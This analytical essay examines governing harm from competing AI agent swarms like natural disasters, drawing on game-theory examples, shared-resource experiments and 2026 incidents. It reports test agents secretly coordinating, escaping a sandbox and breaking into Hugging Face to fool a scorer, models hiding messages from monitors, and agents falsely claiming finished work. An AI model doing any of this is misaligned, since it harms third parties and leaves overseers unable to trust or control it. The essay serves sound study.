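# Many competing AI agent swarms: governing their disruptions as recurring hazards, like natural disasters

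## The scenario: many AI swarms, competing goals and recurring damage

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by acting through software, with little human direction. Companies, hobbyists and criminals already run agents, often in groups, and the groups serve people who want different things. It is easy to imagine a world where many such groups operate at once, nobody controls them all, and their actions occasionally cause an AI disruption, an event that does serious damage, such as stopping a payment system or losing a hospital's records. One proposal is to govern AI disruptions roughly as societies govern storms and earthquakes. Governments and companies would expect them, prepare for them, contain the damage, repair what broke and learn from what happened.

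The proposal looks prudent, but it relies on forecasts about how AI will develop and on a comparison with nature that could too easily excuse the people who build and run agents.

### Agents and the people behind them

Unlike a chatbot, an agent works in a loop. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a system that plans how to make progress, acts with the tools it has, observes the result, and repeats these three steps. Suppose someone asks an agent for a flight to Lisbon under 200 euros. The agent searches, finds the cheap fare gone, tries the day before, fills in the form, pays, and checks that a confirmation has arrived. A language model does the planning, and ordinary software turns its text into clicks and payments. Verbs like "plan" and "negotiate" are shorthand for a pattern of behaviour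 and don't imply human-like understanding or intent.

An agent usually involves at least two parties, a developer and a deployer. The developer trains the AI model or builds the agent. The deployer puts the agent to work and sets its task and permissions. If a dental practice uses an agent to reschedule appointments, the practice is the deployer. The firm that built the agent and the laboratory that trained its model are both developers, though the laboratory may not know that the practice uses it. A deployer can also be one person at home. Consumer agents such as OpenClaw and Hermes take on open-ended requests, and Reid and colleagues observe that their users don't need approval from a risk or compliance department before switching one on.

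A swarm is a group of agents that share information or divide work to reach an objective. A common example is a coding assistant that splits a job into parts and starts several agents to work on them at the same time.

Agents have competing objectives when their goals cannot all be fully met, because they serve different parties or need the same resource. They don't have to be hostile. Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied meeting scheduling in *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*. In one set-up, several students' agents each sought half an hour with the same busy professor. Although all the agents were honest and competent, the professor's agent tended to hand out slots first come, first served, and it turned later students away instead of moving earlier bookings to fit more of them in. Nearly every run succeeded with one student, but six in ten did with five.

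Agents' goals can also be directly opposed. In a 2025 essay for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva imagine two states whose agents attack and defend computer networks. The attacking agent learns that more aggressive attacks get it further into the network, and the defending agent learns that striking back protects the network better than staying passive, so the two escalate. Most real cases will probably fall between the professor's calendar and this one. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) sorts agents' goals into identical, overlapping and directly opposed, and the overlapping ones are easy to overlook because the agents cooperate until their deployers' interests diverge.

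### Three things people call a swarm

The word "swarm" has at least three uses, and an argument that slides between them will go wrong.

In the news of 2026, "swarm" usually means many agents run by one developer. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, gives the example of the roughly 10,000 OpenAI agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. For Chugh and colleagues, too, a swarm has a single principal, meaning one person or organisation on whose behalf all the agents act, so there are no competing interests to settle. Agents can form a swarm without being designed as one. The OpenAI agents that broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in 2026 were meant to work separately but found a way to exchange messages.

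Other writers use "swarm" to mean a whole population of agents run by different, sometimes rival, parties. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) uses "unruly swarms" for populations whose interactions produce behaviour that nobody could predict by aligning each agent on its own. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) prefers "society" and makes individual objectives one of its four defining properties. "Society" is the better word because a population with no common objective contains many swarms, plus some agents that belong to none, and the proposal to borrow from disaster management is about populations like that.

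Researchers on disinformation mean something else again: coordinated fake personas. For Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a malicious AI swarm is a set of AI-controlled agents that

- keeps persistent identities and memory,
- coordinates toward shared objectives while varying its tone and content,
- adapts in real time to how people and platforms respond,
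- needs minimal human oversight, and
- can work across several platforms.

One operator could run thousands of such personas, each with its own style, and the harm comes from readers mistaking the operator for many people. This has mostly not happened yet. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale, and expect campaigns that mix human staff with AI to come first. A persona swarm can be one of the many swarms in the scenario, but it's a poor model for the whole because the operator intends the deception and its effects are gradual.

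In *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, Morris (2026) suggests that rogue agents may be forming tribes rather than swarms. If so, this matters for the definition of a swarm, because a group with its own allegiances may no longer be working toward anything its deployer asked for.

### How much of this exists already

Large swarms exist, and most industries have agents, but rival swarms that routinely deal with each other are much harder to find.

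*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* observes that autonomous agents already interact, program and act together on the web, and that "humans know little about their actions". Reid and colleagues give the fullest picture of business use, based on consultations with online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups. By mid-2026, commercial agents were appearing across most sectors, in two main forms. Some work inside a company, writing code or doing research that staff can check. Others serve customers under strict limits, for example by extracting figures from submitted documents or answering queries from a handbook. Companies had many agents but rarely connected them deliberately, and Reid and colleagues found no organisation that had done so across several business functions. Coworkers' agents do interact by accident when they work on the same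 document, calendar or codebase. Consumers' agents have also begun to use companies' customer services.

This evidence is skewed towards the more cautious firms, which have regulators and reputations to think about. A consultation like this would miss the least careful deployers. The study also gives no headcounts.

The Navier–Stokes swarm had 10,000 agents, and Davenport puts the Hugging Face case at 1,200 agents under test, about 700 of which went on to take part in the break-in. Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026), a tutorial for hobbyists, includes a worked example in which training agents to communicate in a swarm takes about five hours on two high-end chips and costs roughly $50. Such a swarm is far more modest than OpenAI's, but the low cost suggests that many parties will be able to run one.

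### What the scenario leaves out

The scenario's central assumption is that many swarms will coexist indefinitely, with no swarm or single authority controlling the rest. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) expects a similar outcome, in which a few platforms each govern their own agents tightly "with nobody able to settle disputes between them".

Coexisting AI systems can cause harm without any of them trying to take over. Bariach and Law picture a hundred fishing boats that hear a radio warning of whales. Ninety turn back, and the ten that carry on come home with the catch. The next time, fewer will turn back. The pressure to carry on comes from competing in shared waters, so checking any single captain would not reveal it. A takeover by one system, by contrast, would end coexistence. *AI could defeat all of us combined*, an older essay on that danger, describes AI systems "disempowering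 humans entirely". A disaster agency could not manage that, because nobody would be left in a position to run one.

Ordinary crime is harder to separate from this scenario. *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), includes one called "Decentralised mayhem", in which someone strips the safeguards from a freely downloadable model and hackers use it to attack retailers, logistics networks and town governments. As with competing swarms, there are many actors, no one is in charge and the damage keeps coming. But each attack does what the attacker wanted, which makes it a matter for police and better security, whereas much of the damage from competing swarms is a by-product that no deployer ordered. The two can overlap, though. Davenport cites an Anthropic security report on hackers who already direct swarms to study targets and write malware. A criminal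 swarm of this kind belongs in the scenario as one more party, and its clash with the defenders' swarms could do harm that neither side intended.

Some losses involve no distinct event. In December 2025 Anthropic let its Claude agents buy and sell belongings on behalf of 69 employees for a week, and in some runs it randomly assigned each person a stronger or a weaker model. Baronchelli reports that people with the weaker model got worse prices and did not notice. In two simulated runs, the same broken folding bike sold for $65 with the stronger agent and $38 with the weaker one. If this happened across everything people delegate, some of them would gradually lose influence, but there would be no single day on which anybody would call for help. Disaster management has little to offer here because it starts from an event.

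Slow losses and sudden disruptions may also make each other worse. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, argues that separate harms, such as disinformation and the concentration of wealth and power, could interact and together amount to a catastrophe. A society might recover from each disruption, considered separately, and still be much weaker after ten of them.

### The proposal as an argument

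Stated in full, the case for governing AI disruptions as recurring hazards has six premises:

1. Many swarms with competing objectives will operate, and no one will control them all.
2. Their interaction will sometimes do serious damage.
3. Society will be able to recover each time.
4. The damage is regular enough to plan for.
5. The methods of disaster management reduce it at acceptable cost.
6. Treating it as a hazard leaves developers and deployers responsible.

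Premises 1 to 3 are forecasts. Premise 1 would turn out false if one party came to dominate or if governments stopped the swarms from multiplying. Davenport wants the law to forbid large swarms because he estimates that people can keep track of perhaps ten agents. The SIPRI essay also insists that large-scale deployment is a choice that is still open. The $50 tutorial is a reason to doubt that a ban would reach everyone, though a ban on only the very large swarms is more plausible because they need a great deal of computing power. Premise 2 is easier to believe, but the scheduling experiment doesn't establish it, since a student left without a meeting is not serious damage. Someone who holds premise 2 has to explain how small failures like that grow.

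Premise 3 requires society to recover each time, so it isn't enough for recovery to be likely. Suppose every disruption has a 1% chance of being unrecoverable, independently of the others. The chance of recovering from a hundred of them is then 0.99^100, or about 37%. For the premise to hold, the chance of an unrecoverable disruption must be tiny or shrink fast enough as people learn. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* argues that agents with misaligned goals, across species and among human groups, have frequently settled into equilibria short of catastrophe, and that the same should be true of humans and advanced AI. Even if the history is right, avoiding catastrophe frequently is not enough to support premise 3.

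Premises 4 and 5 are practical claims about what planners can do and what it would cost. Premise 4 includes a forecast, but how regular the disruptions must be depends on the plan. An insurer needs to know their frequency and size, while a hospital keeping paper records as a fallback needs to know only that outages happen. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) gives reason to worry about both premises. It lists the parts of a resilient system as prevention, preparation, detection, recovery and adaptation, much as a flood authority would, and warns that each gets harder when the failures may be of a new kind. It adds that people often overlook the cost of resilience.

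Premise 6 is a moral and legal claim, so data about disruptions cannot settle it. A hazard is a process or event that can cause harm. The usual examples, storms and earthquakes, have no author, but agents do. Reid and colleagues hold that each agent should have an identifiable party who answers for it, as a manager answers for staff. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) goes further and looks for things that companies can do, beyond making their own products safer, to help society withstand the risks from agents. Both demands are compatible with preparing for the worst. Responsibility is harder to assign in the cases Baronchelli has in mind when he borrows from Thomas Hobbes the idea that whoever authorises an agent is the author of what it agrees to. Each bargain between two agents then has authors, but the prices and terms that emerge from thousands of such bargains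 have none. If those prices and terms cause the damage, it is not obvious who should pay for it.

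## How agents with competing objectives cause damage nobody intended

Premise 2 holds that interactions among many swarms will sometimes do serious damage. It is believable only if we can explain how agents that do roughly what their deployers asked can cause damage that no deployer asked for, and give some reason to expect that damage to be large.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) distinguishes miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal fail to work together. Conflict happens when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, even though cooperating would have made some of them better off and none worse off. Collusion happens when agents cooperate where people wanted them to compete, such as between rival sellers.

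### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

To demonstrate miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues built simulated drivers from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. They trained one version on the American rule of pulling right for an ambulance and another on an Indian rule of pulling left. Both versions had the same goal and a workable rule, but together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 scenes, compared with 2 for versions without the special training. Hammond and colleagues expect better communication to solve most miscoordination, except where agents have to act in a split second. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, because those problems come from the agents' goals, which more capable agents may pursue more effectively.

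Conflict is the type that matters most for competing swarms, and it can start with something trivial. An assistant could book a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. One such assistant is a nuisance, but if a few thousand people used one, restaurants would have no dinner tables left to book by noon and half their seats empty at eight, and anyone who wanted dinner would have to do the same. Agents could also disrupt banks, which rely on most customers not bothering to move their savings for a slightly better rate. Agents can move the money with little effort, and if enough of them do so at once, a sound bank can run short of cash within a day.

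Competing agents can collude without anyone arranging it. German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017, and a study that Hammond and colleagues cite found that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors. The algorithms likely learned from experience that undercutting a rival is unprofitable when the rival responds within minutes. Drivers lost only a few cents at a time, so this wasn't an AI disruption. Collusion could still make disruptions worse, because many safety schemes use one AI model to monitor another, and models that collude could hide problems from the people relying on those schemes. In one experiment, GPT-4 got hidden messages past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time.

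### A hundred swarms and one service

Swarms that share a resource can overload it when each pursues its own objective. Suppose a mapping service can handle 10,000 requests a second, and 100 delivery companies each run a swarm that sends it 90 a second. The total load is 9,000, so every request is answered. Each swarm could route its vans a little better by sending 120 a second, which would add 30 to the load. If 33 swarms switch, the load is 9,990 and the service still works. If 34 switch, the load is 10,020 and the service fails for all 100 companies.

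Score each swarm by the number of answers it gets per second. The choice then looks like this to any one of them:

| Other swarms sending 120 | Answers if this swarm sends 90 | Answers if this swarm sends 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 32 | 90 | 120 |
| 33 | 90 | 0 |
| 34 or more | 0 | 0 |

Everyone starts in the top row, where a deployer gets 120 requests by abandoning restraint and 90 by keeping it. Restraint by all 100 deployers is therefore not an equilibrium (a state in which no party can do better by changing only its own choice). All 100 will discover the extra 30 requests as they tune their swarms for results.

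There is an equilibrium in which the service survives. If exactly 33 swarms send 120, none of them wants to go back to 90, and none of the other 67 gains by joining them. But nobody has handed out the 33 places, and a swarm that can't see what the others are doing can't tell whether one is free. If all the swarms are in the same position and choose at random, the only stable rate is the one at which both choices pay equally:

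120 × P(at most 32 others send 120) = 90 × P(at most 33 others send 120)

Each swarm then sends 120 about 37% of the time. The service fails in about 78% of seconds, and the average swarm gets 22 answers a second, compared with 90 if all of them had held back. The failure can also persist. Once 35 or more swarms are sending 120, no single swarm can restore the service by holding back, because at least 34 others would still be sending 120, which is enough to make it fail.

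The swarms meet again every second, but the threat of retaliation is unlikely to restrain them. If one greedy second made all the others abandon restraint for good, a cheat would gain 30 answers once and lose 90 in every second after that, so even a very impatient swarm would behave. But the extra 30 requests raise the total load by only a third of one percent, so the other swarms won't notice, and if they did, they wouldn't know whom to blame. The threat also isn't very believable, because carrying it out would wreck a service that they all need. Enforcement has to come from someone who can see each swarm's traffic and penalise one swarm at a time, which is normally whoever runs the service.

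The operator could charge a fee. *Emergent Machina Sapiens Urge Rethinking Multi-Agent Paradigms in Critical Infrastructures* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on power grids and roads, subtracts such a charge from the agent's objective, giving J − αH, where J is whatever the agent was maximising, H measures how much it hoards and α is the penalty per unit. Here H is the number of requests above 90, and an agent does better by holding back once α exceeds the value of one more answer. A company with an urgent delivery can pay to go above 90, and there is room for 33 companies to do so. But the operator has to guess what an answer is worth, and if the fee is too low, all 100 companies pay it and the service still fails.

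A quota doesn't require that guess. With a cap of 100 requests per swarm, the load can't exceed 10,000 whatever the swarms do. But a quota wastes capacity when half the swarms are idle, and a company can get 200 requests by registering two swarms. Reputation works more indirectly. If the operator publishes the names of heavy users and other services then refuse them or charge them more, a swarm may lose more from overuse than 30 answers are worth. This works only if the swarm can't come back under a new name.

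Operators of web services routinely limit requests per customer, and where one company owns the service, a quota largely solves the hundred-swarm problem. The problem is harder when nobody owns the resource. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by how much common governance the agents have. If one organisation runs every agent, it can impose a quota immediately. If several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, each has to persuade the others to accept one. The open internet has no central authority, and the available controls depend on public infrastructure and collective action. The hundred-swarm problem is therefore mild in the first setting and severe in the last, even with identical agents.

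### How language models play such games

The example assumes that agents will take the extra 30 requests. Several experiments from 2026 tested how language models behave when they share a resource.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, motivate their study with almost the same case, a service with limited capacity that many assistants use on behalf of different people. They also note that crawlers competing for AI training data have already knocked small code-hosting sites offline. They asked three inexpensive commercial models to write strategies for three classic games about shared goods, with instructions to look after either themselves or the group. They turned the strategies into code and ran them in the games. Then they simulated 512 users over 2,000 generations, in which users tended to copy whichever set-up was earning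 more.

Larger groups did much worse. On a scale from the worst possible total payoff (0%) to the best (100%), groups of four ended up at 65%, 57% and 91% in the three games. Groups of 64 ended up at 4%, 23% and 15%, with selfish instructions dominant in all three. Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups do better because some happen to consist entirely of cooperators, and these do so well that other users copy them. If half of all users are cooperative, one in sixteen groups of four will consist entirely of cooperators, but almost no groups of 64 will.

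*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested how four copies of the same model managed a shared electricity reserve. Each agent had some solar-style surplus by day but needed more power than that at night, and could draw the difference from the reserve. Together, the four needed 11 kilowatt-hours a night from it. The reserve refilled like a fish stock, fastest when half full, and the experiment varied only the speed of refilling. Each run lasted 24 rounds, and there were 180 runs, including some extra checks. The agents maintained the reserve when it could replace 11 kilowatt-hours or more. When it could replace at most 9.17, they drew it below half full within five to seven rounds on average. Over whole runs it stood between 39% and 58% below the half-full mark, depending on the model, and the agents later ran short of shared power as a result.

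The agents could have avoided this by switching off some flexible demand, and the prompt had warned them that heavy use could reduce everyone's future capacity. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated that purely selfish players would preserve the reserve if they valued each round at 95% of the one before, but would run it down at 90%. So selfish users don't necessarily ruin a shared resource when they can see how much is left and will suffer from the shortage themselves. The language models behaved as though they gave later rounds too little weight, which may be easier to fix than selfishness.

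Smarter agents can do worse when resources are scarce. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents repeatedly decide whether to claim a place on a resource with room for one to six of them. When there was room for more than about half, the sophisticated populations, with varied models and some ability to learn, almost never overloaded it. With less room, they overloaded it more often than agents that flipped weighted coins. With room for only one, the resource was over capacity in 91.5% of rounds, while the luckiest group of agents "won" 84.2% of the time.

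That last contrast is less sinister than it sounds. In Johnson's scoring, an agent wins an overloaded round by staying out of it, so at least nine in ten of those wins went to agents that were holding back. The comparison with coin flips is also a little unfair, because Johnson set the coins' odds to the exact ratio of places to agents, which the other agents didn't know. The models were also tiny by current standards. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, ran a similar game and again found that agents often did worse than coin flips, and that more capable ones caused more failures. According to Johnson, that work included large commercial models. These results are evidence against the hope that more intelligent agents will solve the problem, though they don't establish that intelligence makes things worse in general.

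These experiments share a weakness as evidence for premise 2. Willis and colleagues and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues deliberately left out communication, reputation and sanctions to see what the agents would do without them. Real deployments will usually have some of these, plus a person who notices an outage and reports it. The games also fix the severity of failure in advance. They can show that language models overuse a shared resource when nothing stops them, but not how often this will happen outside the laboratory, or whether it will disrupt a restaurant booking or a hospital. A bigger simulation would not necessarily help because, as Hammond and colleagues point out, one faithful enough to predict real events may be too expensive to run or too complicated to analyse.

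For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents with the consumer software OpenClaw and gave them email accounts, memory, a chat server and the power to run commands on their own virtual machines. Twenty researchers then interacted with the agents for two weeks, partly by trying to break them. The eleven case studies include agents that obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed private information, consumed resources without limit and passed unsafe practices on to other agents. One agent disabled its own email client while trying to keep a secret. In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when it hadn't. Some attacks failed, such as a request for help with forging an email, which the agent refused.

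The realism is useful, but most of the incidents began with a human attacker or a human instruction. The agents rarely took the initiative, and their scheduling software didn't work properly for part of the two weeks. They also had no competing businesses to run. *Agents of Chaos* is good evidence that ordinary agents are easily led to misbehave and that one agent's bad habits can spread to another. It offers little evidence about rivalry, and its eleven cases don't give a failure rate because the researchers were looking for failures.

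### Unruly swarms

Bariach and Law argue that these problems would persist even if developers built well-behaved agents. They expect AI agents to soon face the same choice as the captains who heard the whale warning, but with no harbourmaster, no fines and no reputations. They expect unruly swarms because agents that are aligned individually may not be aligned as a group, and because every environment will include some agents that are not aligned.

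The harbour example illustrates only the reason about mixed populations, since the trouble starts with ten boats that ignore the warning. It would illustrate the other reason if all hundred captains turned away and the whales still died, perhaps because the boats and the pod took the same detour. The two drivers and the ambulance are a real example of this kind.

The significance of the claim about aligned agents depends on what "aligned" means. If an aligned agent faithfully serves its own user, the claim is true but unsurprising, because users want incompatible things. If an aligned agent cares about everyone, the claim is more interesting and the evidence is mixed. Willis and colleagues tested groups in which every strategy was written for the common good. In the game about a depletable resource, the groups using Google's Gemini reached only half of the best possible result once there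 were 64 players, while those using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models did well at every size. Good intentions may often be enough if every agent has them, but that can't be guaranteed when many deployers compete.

Agents that are similar may find it easier to cooperate, but similarity doesn't guarantee it. If the hundred swarms all ran on one model, each could reason that the others would probably choose as it did, and so send 90. Hammond and colleagues discuss this argument, which some decision theorists defend. But the four agents that drained the energy reserve were also copies of one model.

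### Correlated failure, feedback loops and cascades

So far the damage has stayed inside one service. For an AI disruption, something has to make it bigger.

Correlated failure is the simplest way agents cause damage nobody intended. Training a leading model costs so much that a handful of developers supply most of them, and thousands of agents that look unrelated may share the same flaw. In the earlier example of a hundred swarms, say each has a one-in-five chance of switching to 120 on any given day. If they switch independently, about 20 do so on a typical day, and the number reaches 34, enough to make the service fail, about once in 1,400 days. If they all run on one model that makes them switch on the same days, again one day in five, the average load is still 9,600 and each swarm would look the same when tested alone, but the service fails one day in five.

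The usual advice to use a variety of models is good for this problem, because variety protects against a shared flaw. But variety also makes miscoordination more likely, as when the two drivers stopped getting out of the ambulance's way after their developers made them different. A regulator therefore can't simply ask for as much variety as possible.

In a feedback loop, the result of an action becomes a reason for more of the same. In 2011, two pricing programs on Amazon, each reacting to the other, raised the price of a biology textbook to $24 million. If one seller always charges slightly less than its rival and the rival always charges 27% more, each round multiplies the price by nearly 1.27, and a $100 book passes $24 million after about 52 rounds. Nobody bought the textbook, and the price did no harm because nothing depended on it.

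On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes in a crash that involved trading programs far simpler than today's agents. According to the two federal market regulators, a fund manager's program had begun to sell futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion, at a speed that depended on trading volume but not on price. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and rapidly traded them among themselves, which raised the volume and made the selling program sell faster. Prices fell, other buyers withdrew, and prices fell further. An automatic five-second pause at the Chicago exchange stopped this cycle, and the market recovered most of its losses within the hour.

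Later research, summarised by Hammond and colleagues, concluded that the high-speed programs did not cause this "flash crash" but contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market. The crash is the best historical support for premise 2, since each program did more or less what its owner wanted, yet together they contributed to a disaster that no owner wanted. It also suggests caution in predicting how serious such damage will be, because the market had a record of every transaction and an operator that could stop trading, and a pause of a few seconds was enough to stop the fall.

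A cascade is a failure that spreads from one system to others that depend on it. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, a 2025 article, opens with a fictional example set in July 2028. A bug brings down a large internet provider. Its customers' agents try to rent servers from other cloud companies, whose own agents mistake the surge in demand for a cyberattack and block new customers. Businesses switch to on-site computers, electricity demand jumps, and agents at the power utilities impose rolling blackouts. Self-driving cars lose their connection and pull over, blocking ambulances. Finally, the trading agents of millions of small investors add to the confusion.

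The electricity step is probably the least plausible. Moving work from a failed data centre to a company's own machines mostly shifts demand from one place to another, and utilities keep reserves for worse surprises. The whole sequence is also less likely than any single step. If each of five steps had an even chance of following from the one before, all five would happen about 3% of the time. But the cloud companies' part is quite believable, because one firm's emergency plan looks like an attack to the next firm even though both sets of agents are doing their jobs.

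Agents can also spread harm directly through the messages they exchange. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which one doctored image, shared in routine conversation, could subvert a simulated network of up to a million agents. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If every affected agent affects one more in each round, ten rounds reach about a thousand agents and twenty reach a million. Half the time available to stop the spread has therefore gone by the time anyone notices the first thousand.

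### Normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow gives a general explanation for disasters like these. He starts with the near-catastrophe at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where a valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The operators could see only their instruments, and each step they took made sense given those readings. A light in the control room showed only that the control system had ordered the valve to close, but they took it to mean that the valve had closed. Other instruments suggested that there was too much water in the system, so they cut back the emergency cooling.

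Perrow traced such accidents to two properties. A system is complex when its parts affect one another in ways that the designers didn't plan and the operators can't readily see. It is tightly coupled when its steps follow one another so quickly, and with so little slack, that nobody has time to intervene. A university has only the first property, since its problems unfold over months, and a dam has only the second, since engineers understand how it can fail. Where both are present, small faults will eventually combine into a large accident. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the way the system is built, not because they are frequent. Extra safety devices, such as the agents that rented spare servers in the 2028 story, may not help, since each one adds parts that can interact.

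Populations of competing swarms look like a clear case of the systems Perrow described. They are complex in his sense because agents that different companies built for undisclosed purposes meet in combinations that nobody designed. They also act faster than people can follow. Shapira and colleagues' agents reported finishing tasks that they hadn't finished, which misled their owners much as an indicator light misled the operators at Three Mile Island. An agent that receives such a report from another agent will build on it, and may do so several times before a human checks.

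Researchers at Berkeley challenged Perrow's idea that complex, tightly coupled systems must fail. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which fit that description yet have very few serious accidents, and credited constant training and a habit of reporting small errors. The objection is fair, but it is less reassuring for competing agent swarms, because an aircraft carrier has one crew with one purpose. People also have some choice over how tightly a system is coupled. The five-second pause in Chicago loosened the coupling, and a mapping service can do the same by making its heaviest users wait.

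Perrow also argued that such systems need both central control and local discretion, which an organisation can't easily combine. They need central control because tight coupling leaves no time for discussion, and local discretion because they are so complex that only the people closest to a fault can work out what it is. Many competing swarms have no central controller, and the deployers who notice a fault first may prefer not to tell their rivals.

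## What the AI agent incidents of 2026 show

The incidents of 2026 are better evidence of how much damage agents do than laboratory games are, because they happened where there were security staff, moderators and off switches. For each incident, we would like to know whose agents acted, what their objective was, how many there were, who was harmed, how long it took anyone to notice, and what was needed to repair the damage. Some of these answers are still missing.

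### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI had given them ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. To see the models' full ability, it had left off many of the safeguards in its public products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model was responsible for most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol for a smaller part.

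In May, OpenAI's agents, most of which should have been working separately and offline, began leaving each other messages on an internal system, and some of them got onto the internet. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports figures from METR and Redwood Research, outside groups that OpenAI asked to investigate. About 1,200 agents exchanged some 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents mostly discussed tasks that looked impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 included 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

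In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get the test solutions. METR and Redwood, however, concluded that the agents could already produce an answer to any task but expected the automatic scorer to detect their cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had reached its answer, so the attack did not improve their scores.

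Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models or datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, citing OpenAI's technical report, adds that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used accounts belonging to customers of other services and broke into OpenAI itself, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

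Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI, the agents' developer, did. The agents were active at Hugging Face from 9 to 13 July, about four and a half days, until its security team cut off their network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. OpenAI had missed several earlier chances to notice a problem. One of its teams saw an agent using the message board in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, eleven days after it began.

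Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised servers, replaced the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. It also brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to the police. Its staff worked around the clock, but the company didn't disclose the cost in its statement. More than 130 people signed its later technical timeline, which suggests a large effort, though some of them may not have worked on the repairs.

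During the repair, Hugging Face used its own AI agents to reconstruct a log of more than 17,000 events in hours, a task it says would normally take days. The commercial models it tried first had refused to help because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it switched to a freely downloadable model. OpenAI quarantined the research model and put its largest planned training run on hold, at what it called "significant cost".

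### Damage to public websites

OpenAI's agents had also taken over part of DseWiki, a largely dormant German website for programmers that anyone can edit. Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that the agents made more than 15,000 edits there, using the pages to share ways of cheating on their tasks. The agents posted under 3,700 different names, according to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*, but one agent can use several names, so the number of agents is unknown.

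The first posts appeared on 24 May, according to a timeline by the software developer Simon Willison. On 2 June, a moderator cleaned up what looked like spam. Two weeks later the agents returned and made about 13,000 edits in a week. The moderator deleted pages, and the agents posted backup copies. The edits stopped on 22 June, apart from a short burst in early July.

The harm was slight, mostly a moderator's time and a lot of junk on a quiet website. The agents also tried to tamper with the site, which one security researcher considered attempted hacking, though OpenAI disagreed. The delay in identifying who was responsible is more worrying. Independent researchers found the messages in late August, and OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it in September, more than three months after the first posts. The company had probably known for some time. *OpenAI's AI agents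 secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the edits stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site. The same researchers soon found traces on 12 more websites, which they attributed to a different swarm from the one that attacked Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026).

In October the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, announced that it had been a target as well (Greig, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*). It found that OpenAI's agents had sent its sites millions of automated requests, made unapproved test edits, and tried and failed to use a public notepad to fetch data from elsewhere. Some agents took notes about their tasks, but Wikimedia found no evidence that they used its sites to coordinate.

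Those requests may have contributed to an outage of Wikidata's public query service, which researchers and programmers use to search the database of facts behind Wikipedia. The service was badly overloaded for nearly four days from 7 May. At the worst point, half of all outside queries timed out and six servers were giving answers from data more than 20 hours old, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026), citing Wikimedia's review.

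Engineers noticed the trouble on the first day and blamed "a pool of scrapers", programs that copy data in bulk (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad*, 2026). After they limited how many requests each user could make, fewer queries timed out, but the backlog of updates kept growing. The limits also shut out some legitimate users. The engineers didn't find one scraper, which their traffic samples had missed, until the fifth day, 11 May.

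Wikimedia has not said whether that scraper was OpenAI's. We also can't blame the outage on traffic alone, because the query service depends on database software that its makers abandoned in 2018, and a sturdier service might have handled the load. Wikimedia's technology chief, Selena Deckelmann, said that such traffic "adds costs for servers and humans" and that volunteers are the first to clean up after agents.

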